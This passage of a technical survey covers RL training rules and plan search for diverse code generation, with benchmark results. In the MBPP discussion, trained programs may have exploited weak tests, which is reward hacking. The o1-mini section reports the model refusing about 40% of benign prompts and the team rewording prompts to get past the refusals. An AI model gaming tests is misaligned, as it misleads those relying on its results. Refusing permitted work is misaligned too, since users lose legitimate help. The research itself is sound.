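The learning rate can offset a column's overall scale, so only the relative values within each column matter. GRPO gives a lone success 4.6 times the advantage it gives each of six successes. For MaxRL the ratio is 21, and PKPO gives credit only to the lone success.

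These rules favour successes on problems that the policy rarely solves, but they do not favour rare strategies. Two passing programs in the same group get equal advantages under MaxRL, whichever algorithms they use. In the earlier three-strategy example, where 90% of rollouts pass, MaxRL's update points in the same direction as GRPO's and is a third as large. The less common correct strategy still loses share, but more slowly, because these rules give less weight to problems that the policy already solves.

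### What the set rewards did to pass@1 and pass@k

Tajwar and colleagues used MaxRL and GRPO to train Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's on four benchmarks, and its pass@k at large k exceeded that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect checker. In a smaller experiment, they trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO's pass@1 peaked after about 10 passes, and its pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes, and its pass@k fell much less.

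For code, Le Bronnec and colleagues compared two versions of pass@k training, PKPO and Pass@k-RLVR, both with k = 10, against training on correctness alone. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of Python problems: MBPP and two competitive-programming sets, Code-Contest and TACO. Pass@k training often raised pass@100 but lowered pass@1. With Qwen3-8B on TACO, PKPO raised pass@100 from 58.5% to 64.7% and lowered pass@1 from 29.2% to 25.5%. Pass@k-RLVR lowered both, to 54.1% and 15.8%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Pass@k-RLVR, which had to use groups of 10 rollouts while the other methods used 32.

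Programs also became more varied with Pass@k-RLVR and PKPO, although neither rewards variety directly. Diversity, measured by the plagiarism detector JPlag, rose relative to the base model in 67% of comparisons with Pass@k-RLVR, in 60% with PKPO, and in 36% after training on correctness alone.

### Penalizing near-duplicate programs

Le Bronnec and colleagues then rewarded variety directly. Their redundancy-aware rule, JPlag-RLVR, adds a diversity term to the group's reward:

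R = number of passing programs + λ · D

D is the group's JPlag diversity, or 1 minus the average pairwise similarity. The diversity part of a program's advantage is its leave-one-out contribution:

A_i = D(whole group) − D(group without program i)

Suppose a group has three identical programs and a fourth whose similarity to each of them is 0.2. The three pairs that include the fourth program differ by 0.8 and the other three by 0, so the average difference, D, is 0.4. Removing the fourth program would lower D to 0, so that program gets +0.4. Removing one of the copies would raise D to 0.53, so each copy gets −0.13.

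If all four programs pass or all four fail, their ordinary GRPO advantages are zero, but this term still favours the unusual one. When all four fail, this encourages the policy to try something else without indicating what. The diversity term needs the reward for correctness alongside it. When the team removed that reward, diversity rose quickly and the success rate collapsed.

The most reliable results come from five training runs per method with Qwen3-4B:

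| Training rule | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 | TACO pass@1 | TACO pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 72.3% | 87.3% | 25.2% | 51.2% |
| Pass@k-RLVR | 71.6% | 93.2% | 15.7% | 49.7% |
| PKPO | 79.0% | 95.7% | 20.6% | 56.4% |
| JPlag-RLVR | 89.8% | 98.5% | 26.5% | 59.0% |

On TACO, JPlag-RLVR raised pass@100 without the loss of pass@1 that pass@k training caused. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and with Olmo3-7B on Code-Contest its pass@100 was 41.2%, the same as training on correctness alone and below PKPO's 45.0%. JPlag-RLVR also had more tuning, since the team chose λ from four or five values for each dataset but fixed k in advance for the other two methods.

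The jump of more than 17 points in pass@1 on MBPP is surprising because the term doesn't take correctness into account. More varied rollouts may have produced working solutions that training then reinforced. Or some programs may have exploited weak tests, a risk that the team acknowledges for any training of this kind. Testing on MBPP+, which has more tests per problem, would help decide between these explanations.

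The rule also increased the variety of the correct programs. With Qwen3-8B on MBPP, JPlag diversity among them was 0.92, compared with 0.28 after training on correctness alone. When the team grouped similar correct programs, the effective number of groups rose from 17 to 81. For one problem, which asks whether some subset of a list adds up to a target, the groups included programs that build up a set of reachable sums, fill in a table of true and false values, or search recursively. These are different strategies, but an entry-level exercise is unlikely to have 81 of them, so much of the added variety must lie in how the programs implement a strategy.

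The gain depended on the similarity measure. In shorter runs on MBPP, a reward for programs with few tokens in common achieved most of the gain, reaching 86.5% pass@1 and 98.4% pass@100. A reward based on the Vendi score, computed from embeddings, had almost no effect.

### Replaying an archive of different solutions

*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) protects particular solutions instead of rewarding variety in general. Before training, the frozen base model generates an archive of correct answers that take different approaches. The policy then keeps training on these answers.

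The task is text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The archive covers 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions. The base model first writes some correct queries, and a second language model uses them to list possible approaches, including ones not yet seen. For each question, the archive has a grid of cells, each defined by an approach and structural features such as joins or subqueries. The search picks an approach that the archive lacks, shows the base model an existing solution and asks for a new one using that approach. If the new query returns the right result, it goes into the cell for the approach it actually took, replacing any longer query there. This method, called MAP-Elites, more than doubled the number of cells that ordinary sampling had filled.

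Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = (1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · replay loss

The replay loss is the average negative log-probability per token of queries drawn from the archive, and μ is 0.05. Moussa and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base for 100 steps and drew 128 samples for each test question. They counted two queries as different strategies if their syntax trees differed in structure. On BIRD, the benchmark that supplied the training questions, the results were as follows:

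| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Distinct correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.3% | 73.6% | – |
| GRPO | 52–56% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 52–56% | 73.7% | 6.2 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |

A different team tested MaxRL in this study, and it again avoided GRPO's loss of pass@128. EliteReplay had about the same pass@128 as MaxRL but found nearly 50% more strategies. It also kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, while the methods developed outside the study kept 34% to 39%. On Spider, a second benchmark with unfamiliar databases, EliteReplay had the highest pass@1 (78.6%) and the highest pass@128 of the trained models (93.2%).

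Replaying ordinary correct samples from the base model gave a slightly higher pass@128 than replaying the archive, so the search for different approaches improved variety but not coverage. When the team trained on the archive first and then ran GRPO without replay, pass@1 reached 56.9%, but pass@128 fell to 68.5% and the number of strategies to 3.0, almost the same as with GRPO alone.

The extra variety helped with ambiguous questions. Each question in AmbiQT has two valid readings. With 128 samples, the base model covered both readings for 37.0% of questions, compared with 27.0% after training with EliteReplay and 4.2% after training with GRPO, so training lost some of the original range even with replay.

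Another method in the comparison, SetPO, gives each rollout a bonus for the semantic diversity it adds to its group. It resembles JPlag-RLVR, but its pass@128 on BIRD was only 68% to 69%, about the same as GRPO's. Together with the Vendi reward's weak result on MBPP, this suggests that how well a diversity bonus works for code depends heavily on how the trainer measures similarity. The evidence for EliteReplay so far comes from only one model and one kind of task.

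### Strategies that never appear

Apart from replay, all these rules reweight answers the policy has already sampled. MaxRL's update is zero when every rollout fails, and so is the advantage in pass@k training. The diversity term compares only the programs in the group. A strategy missing from the rollouts gets no direct credit under these rules.

Training can go a long time without sampling a rare strategy. In the MBPP experiments, Le Bronnec and colleagues made 15 passes over the training problems with up to 32 rollouts per problem, for at most 480 attempts at each. A strategy that the policy uses once in a thousand attempts has a 62% chance of never appearing in 480. Higher entropy may improve those odds, but it doesn't favor the rare strategy over other alternatives. When an update lowers the logit of a failed choice, the softmax redistributes the lost probability among the alternatives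 in proportion to their current probabilities, so a rare strategy gains very little.

EliteReplay partly avoids this limit because its search prompts the frozen base model to use a specific approach, instead of relying on that approach to appear by chance. But the archive can hold only what the base model wrote in response. If the policy learns to carry out a new approach partway through training, the archive can't preserve it.

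## How does search over natural-language plans work, and what did it gain?

Most changes to the training rules can reinforce only strategies that the policy already samples. Plan search leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first describes several strategies in ordinary language, then writes a program for each, so variety depends less on randomly sampling code tokens.

Wang and colleagues applied this approach to code generation in September 2024 with PlanSearch. Models were already writing plans before writing code, but *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) credits PlanSearch with being the first to treat planning as an explicit search. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024 and much weaker than the models of late 2026.

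### How much depends on the plan?

Searching over plans makes sense only if a model can usually turn a correct plan into a correct program. Wang and colleagues tested this by translating working programs back into plans. GPT-4o made 1,000 attempts at each LiveCodeBench problem, and the team dropped the problems it never solved. For each remaining problem, a language model described a passing program in ordinary language, at various lengths, and GPT-4o-mini tried the problem with that description in its prompt. Descriptions of only about ten tokens raised accuracy significantly, and longer ones raised it further.

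The short descriptions are the best evidence that the idea matters, because ten tokens can name an algorithm but leave almost all of the implementation to the model. A long description may also contain details from the working program. The team kept only problems that GPT-4o had solved at least once, so the test left out those where even a good plan might not have helped.

In the experiment described earlier, where GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans and 25 programs for each, success rates moved towards 0% or 100% once the plan was fixed. Sampling error is too small to explain this. If every plan for a problem led to a passing program 40% of the time, rates measured on 25 programs would mostly fall between 20% and 60%. The team had also removed problems that GPT-4o-mini always or never solved, so very easy and very hard problems can't explain the extreme rates.

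Consider the extreme case in which a plan either always works or never does, and suppose one in ten of a model's plans works. Fifty programs written from a single plan then have a 10% chance of including one that passes. Writing one program from each of fifty independent plans raises that chance to 99.5%. Real plans are not independent, because a model produces some plans more often than others, just as it does with programs.

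A later experiment with expert plans shows that implementing a plan can also be a serious obstacle. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 83 contest problems, with and without an explanation of the solution written by the problem's setter or tester. The explanation raised the average success rate from 23.2% to 37.7%. GPT-5's rate rose from 67.5% to 83.1%, but on the hardest third of the problems it still failed 38% of the time when given the correct algorithm.

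Plans also transfer between models. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model write a plan and another write the code, with any optional thinking mode switched off. On 175 LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 37.7% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 27.4% without a plan. A small model can therefore implement many solutions that it might not have found itself, although here a larger and newer model wrote the plans.

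### From observations to programs

The simplest version of plan search is IdeaSearch, which Wang and colleagues built for comparison. The model reads the problem and writes a plan in ordinary language for solving it. In a separate call, the same model uses the problem and the plan to write a program. Repeating this produces many programs, each with its own plan, but nothing in the method pushes a new plan to differ from earlier ones.

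PlanSearch adds structure to the planning stage:

1. The model reads the problem and writes several observations, usually three to six. These are short hints, such as "use binary search".
2. The software forms every subset of at most two observations, including the empty subset.
3. For each subset, the model reads the problem and the chosen observations, and derives new, second-order observations from them.
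4. The software forms every subset of at most two from each new set. Each of these subsets, together with the observations that led to it, is a leaf of the tree.
5. The model writes a plan for each leaf, quoting the observations it uses.
6. The software tells the model to suppose that the plan is wrong. The model criticises it and writes an alternative.
7. The model turns each plan into pseudocode, and the pseudocode into a Python program.

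With n observations, the number of subsets of at most two is

l = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 subsets of at most two. If each subset leads to four second-order observations, those form another 11 subsets, for a total of 121 leaves. The critique step doubles the number of plans to 242, and each plan becomes one program. Three observations at each step would give 98 programs, and five would give 512. In practice, the method usually produced 300 to 400 programs.

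In the duplicate-finding example, the subsets can counteract a strong preference. Suppose the policy uses a set 95% of the time, so that 50 ordinary samples include only two or three programs that do anything else. If one of four first-order observations is that sorting puts equal elements next to each other, 4 of the 11 subsets include it, one of them on its own. About a third of the tree therefore starts with a hint to sort, even if the policy would rarely sort unprompted. The model can still ignore the hint, so the final prompts require exact quotation and the team added the pseudocode step.

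The software never checks whether an observation is true, and Wang and colleagues expect many to be false. The observations are meant to push the model towards ideas it would not otherwise try. A false observation may waste every program based on it, especially because later prompts describe the observations as correct.

PlanSearch also extends every branch and runs no tests until the programs are complete. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) points out that it uses no traditional search algorithm, such as A* or Monte Carlo tree search, which extend branches according to how promising they look. Extending every branch limits its depth, since a third layer of four observations would produce 1,331 leaves and 2,662 plans. The model also doesn't see the plans from other branches, so two branches can arrive at the same strategy. The iterative generation that Jangra and Muresan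 tested avoids this by showing the model its earlier solutions.

Wang and colleagues varied parts of the design with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench. Adding layers of observations raised pass@k once k was above about 50. Changing the maximum subset size between one and three made little difference, and the pseudocode and criticism steps helped only slightly. Most of the benefit over IdeaSearch therefore seems to come from building new observations on earlier ones, at least for this small model.

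### Results at 200 attempts

The main test used LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024, after the cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data in April. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated sampling, 200 | IdeaSearch, 200 | PlanSearch, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
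| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

For the four models without built-in reasoning, PlanSearch gained 12 to 21 percentage points over repeated sampling. IdeaSearch alone achieved 53% to 79% of that gain. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writing a plan first added 14.6 points, and the tree of observations added another 6.8. With GPT-4o, the two methods differ by 2.6 points, which is a handful of problems on a benchmark of a few hundred at most.

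On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, repeated sampling already solved 82% to 98% of problems within 200 attempts, and PlanSearch added 1.3 to 10.7 points.

The gain is harder to interpret because the baseline prompt for repeated sampling told the model to return only the program, with no written reasoning first. Some of the improvement may come from reasoning before coding, whether or not the plans differ. That would also help explain the result for o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. The team also ran a fairer chain-of-thought baseline, in which the model reasons and writes the program in a single reply. IdeaSearch did somewhat better than this baseline, though by the team's description the gap was smaller.

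### More attempts, fewer submissions

PlanSearch often lowered pass@1. The drop was especially large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, even though that combination had the highest score at 200 attempts. When programs are spread over many ideas, fewer of them use the model's first choice, which is usually correct. On LiveCodeBench, PlanSearch did not clearly outperform repeated sampling until four attempts were allowed.

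A user can recover much of this loss by running the few public tests that come with each problem and discarding the programs that fail them. With this filter, PlanSearch on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.1% of the problems within 20 submissions, about the same as within 200 unfiltered ones. The filter also raised pass@1 to well above that of repeated sampling, which matters a great deal in a contest that penalises wrong submissions. But it doesn't reduce computation, because the model still has to write all the programs before any can be filtered out. A program that passes the public tests may also still fail the hidden ones.

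Averaged over the three benchmarks, each PlanSearch program took about 1,428 generated tokens, compared with 244 for a directly sampled program. The table above compares 200 PlanSearch programs with 200 direct samples, but 200 PlanSearch programs use as many tokens as about 1,170 direct samples. When Wang and colleagues plotted success against tokens instead of attempts, PlanSearch did better from about 10,000 tokens per problem, which is enough for seven PlanSearch programs or 41 direct samples. These counts include only generated tokens, so they leave out the extra computation PlanSearch needs to process the problem and the observations again at each step.

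### Does diversity explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more varied ideas. For each model and method, they compared the diversity score D, based on the share of program pairs with different ideas, with the relative gain from extra attempts:

gain = (pass@200 − pass@1) / pass@1

The two rose together on all three benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the comparison covers five models and three methods, or 15 points in total.

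Some of this pattern comes from the gain formula itself. The formula uses each method's own pass@1, so a method that does worse on the first attempt appears to gain more from later ones. A method that reaches 77% at 200 attempts has a gain of 0.91 if its pass@1 is 40.3%, but 1.57 if its pass@1 is 30%. PlanSearch tends to both raise D and lower pass@1, which strengthens the correlation even where pass@200 doesn't change.

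The o1-mini result has a similar problem. Its programs had low diversity and its gain was small, as the team's explanation predicts, but its high starting score also limited how large the gain could be. A model that solves 69.5% of problems on its first attempt can have a gain of at most 0.44, compared with 1.48 for a model that starts at 40.3%.

D also depends on GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models under test, to judge whether two programs use different ideas. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 40 programs per problem and had it compare every pair, up to 780 in all. They don't report checking its judgments against human raters. If it tends to treat longer or more elaborate programs as different ideas, D will overstate the diversity of a method that produces them.

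Experiments that change diversity directly are more informative than correlations between existing methods. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity* (2025) varied the role or instruction in a coding prompt and compared this with direct sampling and with adding lines of nonsense poetry. The pass rate at 100 attempts improved when the change made the programs less alike. In mathematics, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained a model to suggest concepts to another model. On held-out problems, the effective number of distinct solutions rose from 50.4 with repeated sampling to 73.0 with the best version, and the methods ranked in the same order by diversity as by gain in pass@k.

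These results support the link, but they don't show that diversity is worth pursuing for its own sake. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026), which steers a search away from lines of reasoning it has already explored, treats diversity only as a diagnostic, because more diversity doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

### Counting programs that share a tree

The standard pass@k estimator assumes independent samples, but every program in a PlanSearch tree derives from the same first set of observations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the bias to be small at k = 200.

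Here the estimator measures the chance that k programs picked at random from one finished tree include a passing one. Suppose half of all trees for a problem contain a useful observation and a fifth of the programs in those trees pass, while the other trees contain no passing program. Over all trees, 10% of programs pass. Two hundred independent programs with that pass rate would almost certainly include a success, but 200 programs from a single tree include one only about half the time. Averaged over many trees, the estimator gives about one half, which is the correct chance of success for a user who runs PlanSearch once. Dependence among programs from the same tree therefore doesn't inflate the scores at 200 attempts, but it does make them noisier, because a single tree gives a result near 0 or 1 for such a problem.

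Scores for small k are a less reliable guide to token use. A tree with 242 programs needs only 12 prompts for observations, but a user who wants just seven programs, from seven different branches, may need eight. The average of 1,428 tokens per program is for the full tree, so the true break-even point is probably somewhat above 10,000 tokens.

### Does the gain survive on newer models?

An independent rerun reproduced the gain, but only on GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the original models. The LiveCodeBench results, from September 2024, appear in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the documentation for optillm, an open-source program by Asankhaya Sharma that implements many inference methods. PlanSearch raised pass@5 from 50.6% to 59.3% and pass@10 from 53.3% to 63.5%. This implementation did not reduce pass@1, which was 44.0% with PlanSearch and 43.9% without it.

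The original run with o1-mini is still the closest thing to a full test on a reasoning model. PlanSearch trailed repeated sampling at low k and led by half a point at k = 200, where both methods scored above 90% and there was little room for a larger difference. The model at first refused about 40% of the prompts, probably because OpenAI was trying to keep its hidden reasoning private, so the team used a different setup from the other runs. They removed words such as "step" and "quote" from the prompts, dropped the pseudocode stage and sent any prompts o1-mini still refused to GPT-4o.

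Later studies test parts of the idea on newer models. Hadhoud and colleagues had each of 19 models write one plan of its own before coding. The average success rate barely changed, from 23.2% without a plan to 23.1% with one. GPT-5 solved one more problem out of 83, o3 fell from 51.8% to 45.8%, and DeepSeek R1 rose from 28.9% to 45.8%. R1 did slightly better with its own plans than with expert-written ones (43.4%), so some of its improvement may come from a second round of reasoning. A single plan provides no variety, and a wrong one can commit the model to a bad approach. These results count against planning as a routine first step on such problems, but they don't show whether many different plans would help.

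CePO, a method from the chip company Cerebras, writes several plans, but it also uses self-criticism and chooses among several answers. In results from March 2025, also in the optillm documentation, CePO raised the reasoning model QwQ 32B's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 44.3% to 51.5%. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 scored about the same with CePO (47.2%) as without it (47.3%).

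*GuidedSampling* (2025) is closer to PlanSearch. The model first lists concepts that might help with a problem, then writes several solutions using each one. This improved pass@50 on HumanEval by an average of 11.3% over repeated sampling across the models tested. The gain differed between models, depending on whether they could come up with diverse, relevant concepts. With a fixed budget of 100 calls, more concepts helped at first, but performance fell when too few calls were left to write solutions for each one. The best split between concepts and solutions therefore depends on how reliably a model implements a good idea.

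*Sketch-and-Verify* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) is the most direct recent test in code. The model names several different strategies and writes a sketch for each, which is a program with some expressions left blank. It then fills in each sketch several times. To choose a final answer, the software runs the completed programs on 50 generated inputs, groups the programs that produce identical outputs, and returns the shortest program in the largest group. The team applied the same selection method to programs sampled in the ordinary way, so the two approaches differ mainly in how the model generates the programs.

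On 19 HumanEval+ problems where the first answer of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had failed, ten programs from two strategies solved 11, and ten ordinary samples solved 5. With 100 programs each, the scores were 15 and 10. But the advantage disappeared on the full benchmark:

| Model | Single answer | 100 ordinary samples | 100 programs from 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
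| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.3% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 85.4% | 92.7% | 92.1% |

For Flash Lite, the last two columns correspond to 152 and 151 problems out of 164, so losses on the other problems must have offset the strategies' gains on the hard ones. The strategies' lead on the hard problems may also depend on what they are compared with. In the team's list of the most cost-effective Flash Lite set-ups for those 19 problems, a majority vote over 100 ordinary samples ranks above the versions with two and five strategies.

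Jiang and colleagues suggest that forcing a model to try alternative strategies helps a weak model, whose default strategy is often wrong, but can hurt a strong one by replacing a good default. Their results fit this explanation, but the stronger models had almost no room to improve on HumanEval+, and all three models ran at a low thinking level. Upgrading the model was also more effective than searching. With one answer per problem, Gemini 3 Flash solved 17 of the 19 hard problems, at about a twenty-fifth of the cost of 100 strategy-based programs from Flash Lite.

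To keep a strong default, a model can try it first and plan only if it fails. *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking direct attempts against generated tests. After several attempts fail, a planner splits the problem into smaller parts. Averaged over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions, this beat the best of five direct samples by 6.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.8 points with Qwen3-32B, at roughly 1.4 to 1.5 times the cost. It also scored higher than FunCoder, which always plans first, at a little over half the cost. *PaT* uses plans to make a problem easier, not to widen the range of strategies, so it is only indirect evidence for PlanSearch.

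Plans can also help by supplying information that the model lacks. *MutaGReP* (2025) searches a tree of plans that refer to the contents of a code repository. Given the instructions alone, o1 scored 36.1% and o1-mini scored 21.0%. Plans written by GPT-4o, a weaker model than o1, raised those scores to 51.1% and 50.0%. The score measures overlap and does not come from running tests. Since the plans included information about the repository, the gain can't be credited to a wider choice of strategies.

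Wang, Sun and colleagues tested the newest models in this line of work. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 66.9% of their LiveCodeBench problems when it wrote both the plan and the code, and Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.1% when it wrote the code from the same plans. Even with a 2026 model, then, a written plan can contain most of what another model needs to solve a problem. But Wang, Sun and colleagues measured only pass@1, with optional thinking switched off, and did not search for different plans. So far, PlanSearch's large gains at 200 attempts have been shown only for models that did little reasoning of their own before writing code.

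## What happens when the model explores through plans during training?

Plan search does not change a model's weights, so the model has to repeat the search for every new problem. During training, the policy can write a plan before each program. Tests then score the program, and the update reinforces both the plan and the program. If a rare plan leads to a passing program, the policy learns from a success that ordinary sampling would probably have missed. Yang and colleagues describe variation between whole strategies as an open opportunity, since most existing methods vary tokens or local decisions.

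Writing a plan first doesn't guarantee variety. A plan commits the policy to one approach, and training can reinforce a frequently sampled plan just as it reinforces a frequently sampled token.

### Reasoning narrows the action that follows

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. At each step, an agent normally reasons in words and then gives a short action. Zhang and Zhang measured action entropy, which is the average token entropy within the action alone, and calculated how much reasoning reduces it:

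ΔH = H(action | observation) − H(action | observation, reasoning)

On ALFWorld, ΔH generally stayed positive during training, so actions were more predictable after reasoning than without it. Zhang and Zhang call this exploration contraction. Reasoning also seemed to hold back some kinds of training. These are the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld:

| Training method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
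|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.7% | 19.9% |
| PPO | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| DAPO | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 83.6% |

Removing the reasoning raised the scores of GRPO and DAPO on both benchmarks and at both model sizes tested (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), but it lowered PPO's score in three of four cases.

The proposed remedy, Act-before-Reasoning, first trains the agent to choose an action and then justify it, with a higher temperature on the tokens that decide the action. The agent then trains in the usual order, reasoning before it acts. With the smaller model, this method reached a success rate of 83% on ALFWorld and 64% on WebShop, compared with 73% and 57% for GRPO. But GRPO without reasoning had reached 83.6% and 62.8%, so most of the gain may come from leaving out the reasoning early on.

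Low action entropy after reasoning doesn't prove that an agent explores less. The variety of its actions over many attempts has two parts:

H(action) = H(action | plan) + I(plan; action)

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the plan reduces uncertainty about the action. Suppose a policy picks one of four plans with equal probability, and each plan determines a different algorithm. Given the plan, the entropy of the algorithm is 0, but across many samples the policy uses all four algorithms, with an entropy of 1.39 nats. If the policy writes the same plan every time, both entropies are 0, so entropy measured after the plan can't distinguish the two policies.

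*DualSpec* (2026), a study of research agents, notes that knowing the reasoning can't increase the average entropy of the action. In the study, reasoning made search queries much less uncertain but page visits only slightly less so, because the retrieved content had already made the visits predictable. Some drop in entropy is therefore normal when a plan is informative. It limits exploration only if the plans are too alike or differ in ways that don't affect the action.

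Raising the temperature of the whole output from 0.6 to 1.2 moved the smaller model's success rate from 73% to 75% on ALFWorld and from 57% to 56% on WebShop. Zhang and Zhang suspect that this made the agents' reasoning more varied without much effect on their actions.

### Strategy-Guided Exploration

A method from Apple tries to make the plans differ in substance. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, change how the policy samples its rollouts and leave the reward alone. Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE) needs no stronger model and no reference solutions. For programming, it works as follows:

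1. The policy receives a problem and starts 16 rollouts. The prompt asks for a plan under one heading and the code under another.
2. The software samples the plan's tokens at a temperature of 1.2 and all other tokens at 0.7. This is called mixed-temperature sampling.
3. With probability 0.25, the prompt also includes a plan that failed on the same problem earlier in training, along with the test output. It tells the policy to criticise the failed plan and write a better one.
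4. If the prompt has no failed plan, it includes an earlier successful plan as inspiration with probability 0.1. About two-thirds of plans involve neither kind of reflection.
5. The software runs the program. The policy sees any errors or failed tests, then writes a second plan and a second program.
6. The software stores the plans as successes or failures, discarding the oldest when a store of 32 is full, and a GRPO update follows.

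Mixed-temperature sampling addresses the problem that high temperatures also cause errors in the code. In the earlier example, a policy uses strategy B 5% of the time and then writes 200 tokens that must all be correct. At a temperature of 0.7 throughout, only 1.5% of its programs use B and contain no errors. This rises to 3.1% at 1.2 throughout, and to 7.9% when the policy chooses the strategy at 1.2 and writes the code at 0.7.

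Szot and colleagues found a similar pattern in the untrained model on programming problems. Sampling the plan at a high temperature and the rest at a lower one gave the highest pass@16, but pass@1 fell. The higher pass@16 can be worth the lower pass@1 during training, because GRPO needs at least one success in a group to learn from a hard problem.

The team built SGE on GRPO with most of DAPO's modifications. They left out the wider upper clip because they found it broadly harmful in all their environments. This result adds to the conflicting evidence on whether widening the clip helps.

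### The coding experiment

In the main coding experiment, the team trained Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, on 606 problems labelled "hard" in a LeetCode collection and tested it on another 228 held-out problems. The model could write two programs per episode, and the reward was 1 if all the tests passed within two seconds and 0 otherwise.

Before training, the model solved 69% of the training problems (418) at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts no longer helped. By the end of training, the best baseline reached a pass@1 of 64% on these problems, and SGE reached 73%. To average 73%, a policy must at least sometimes solve 73% of the problems, or about 442. SGE therefore learned to solve at least two dozen problems that the base model had failed to solve in every attempt, which is relevant to the dispute over whether RLVR can extend a model's abilities.

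Each update used 1,024 rollouts, so SGE and GRPO each made about 1,700 attempts per problem in the first 1,000 updates. The number of attempts therefore doesn't explain SGE's lead over GRPO. The comparison with the other baselines is less even, because training with SGE and GRPO ran for longer.

Success on training problems can include solutions that the policy has learned for those problems alone. The results on unseen tasks, averaged over three runs, are a better measure of general ability:

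| Environment | Untrained | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Controlling phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Simulated household tasks (LangR) | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Operating simulated apps through code (AppWorld, easy tasks) | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

SGE solved about 16 more of the 228 programming problems than GRPO did. The policy scored 73% on the training problems but 29.2% on new ones, which suggests that much of what it learned did not transfer. The evidence that SGE raises the ceiling is also narrower than the evidence that it improves training. SGE's pass@1 exceeded the base model's ceiling in programming and the household simulation, but not on AndroidWorld or AppWorld. On those two, the trained policy exceeded the ceiling only when it had many attempts.

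### What made the difference?

Szot and colleagues gave every baseline the same prompt asking for a plan that SGE used, so the prompt can't explain SGE's advantage. In a separate comparison, GRPO with the prompt did only slightly better than GRPO without it, and the version without it was run only once. SGE differs from the GRPO baseline in its mixed temperatures and its reflection.

To test these parts, the team trained Qwen3-8B on 144 hard problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all of 256 attempts. Using a temperature of either 0.7 or 1.2 for every token gave worse results than mixing the two. Removing reflection also worsened results, and reflection on failed plans mattered more than reflection on successful ones. The link to the ceiling result is weaker because Qwen3-8B is twice as large as Qwen3-4B and may be able to solve some of the problems that the smaller model could not.

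SGE also depends on the policy's ability to plan. On these problems, it improved training for the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. A 600-million-parameter model stayed close to 0% with GRPO, and SGE barely helped. These comparisons used a single run for each model, but the smallest model's result is plausible, because a model has to write a good plan and carry it out to benefit from planning.

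Two baselines were meant to encourage exploration without varying the plans directly. One added a token-entropy bonus to each token's advantage, capped at half the advantage's size so it could never turn a penalty into a reward. The other, random network distillation, rewarded novelty in failed attempts. It trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed random network, and a large prediction error indicates that the policy's output is unfamiliar. Both baselines raised token entropy, but neither took the policy past the base model's ceiling.

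*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that concentrating learning on the tokens that express planning increased the variety of strategies and improved accuracy, whereas an entropy bonus on all tokens was counterproductive.

Szot and colleagues also counted how many different outcomes each policy produced per problem, treating every distinct set of failed tests as one outcome. SGE produced more different outcomes than GRPO throughout training. This count is better evidence of useful exploration than token entropy, because renaming a variable changes the tokens but not which tests fail. It still doesn't measure the number of strategies, since one algorithm with two different bugs can produce two outcomes, and all correct programs produce the same outcome even if they use different algorithms.

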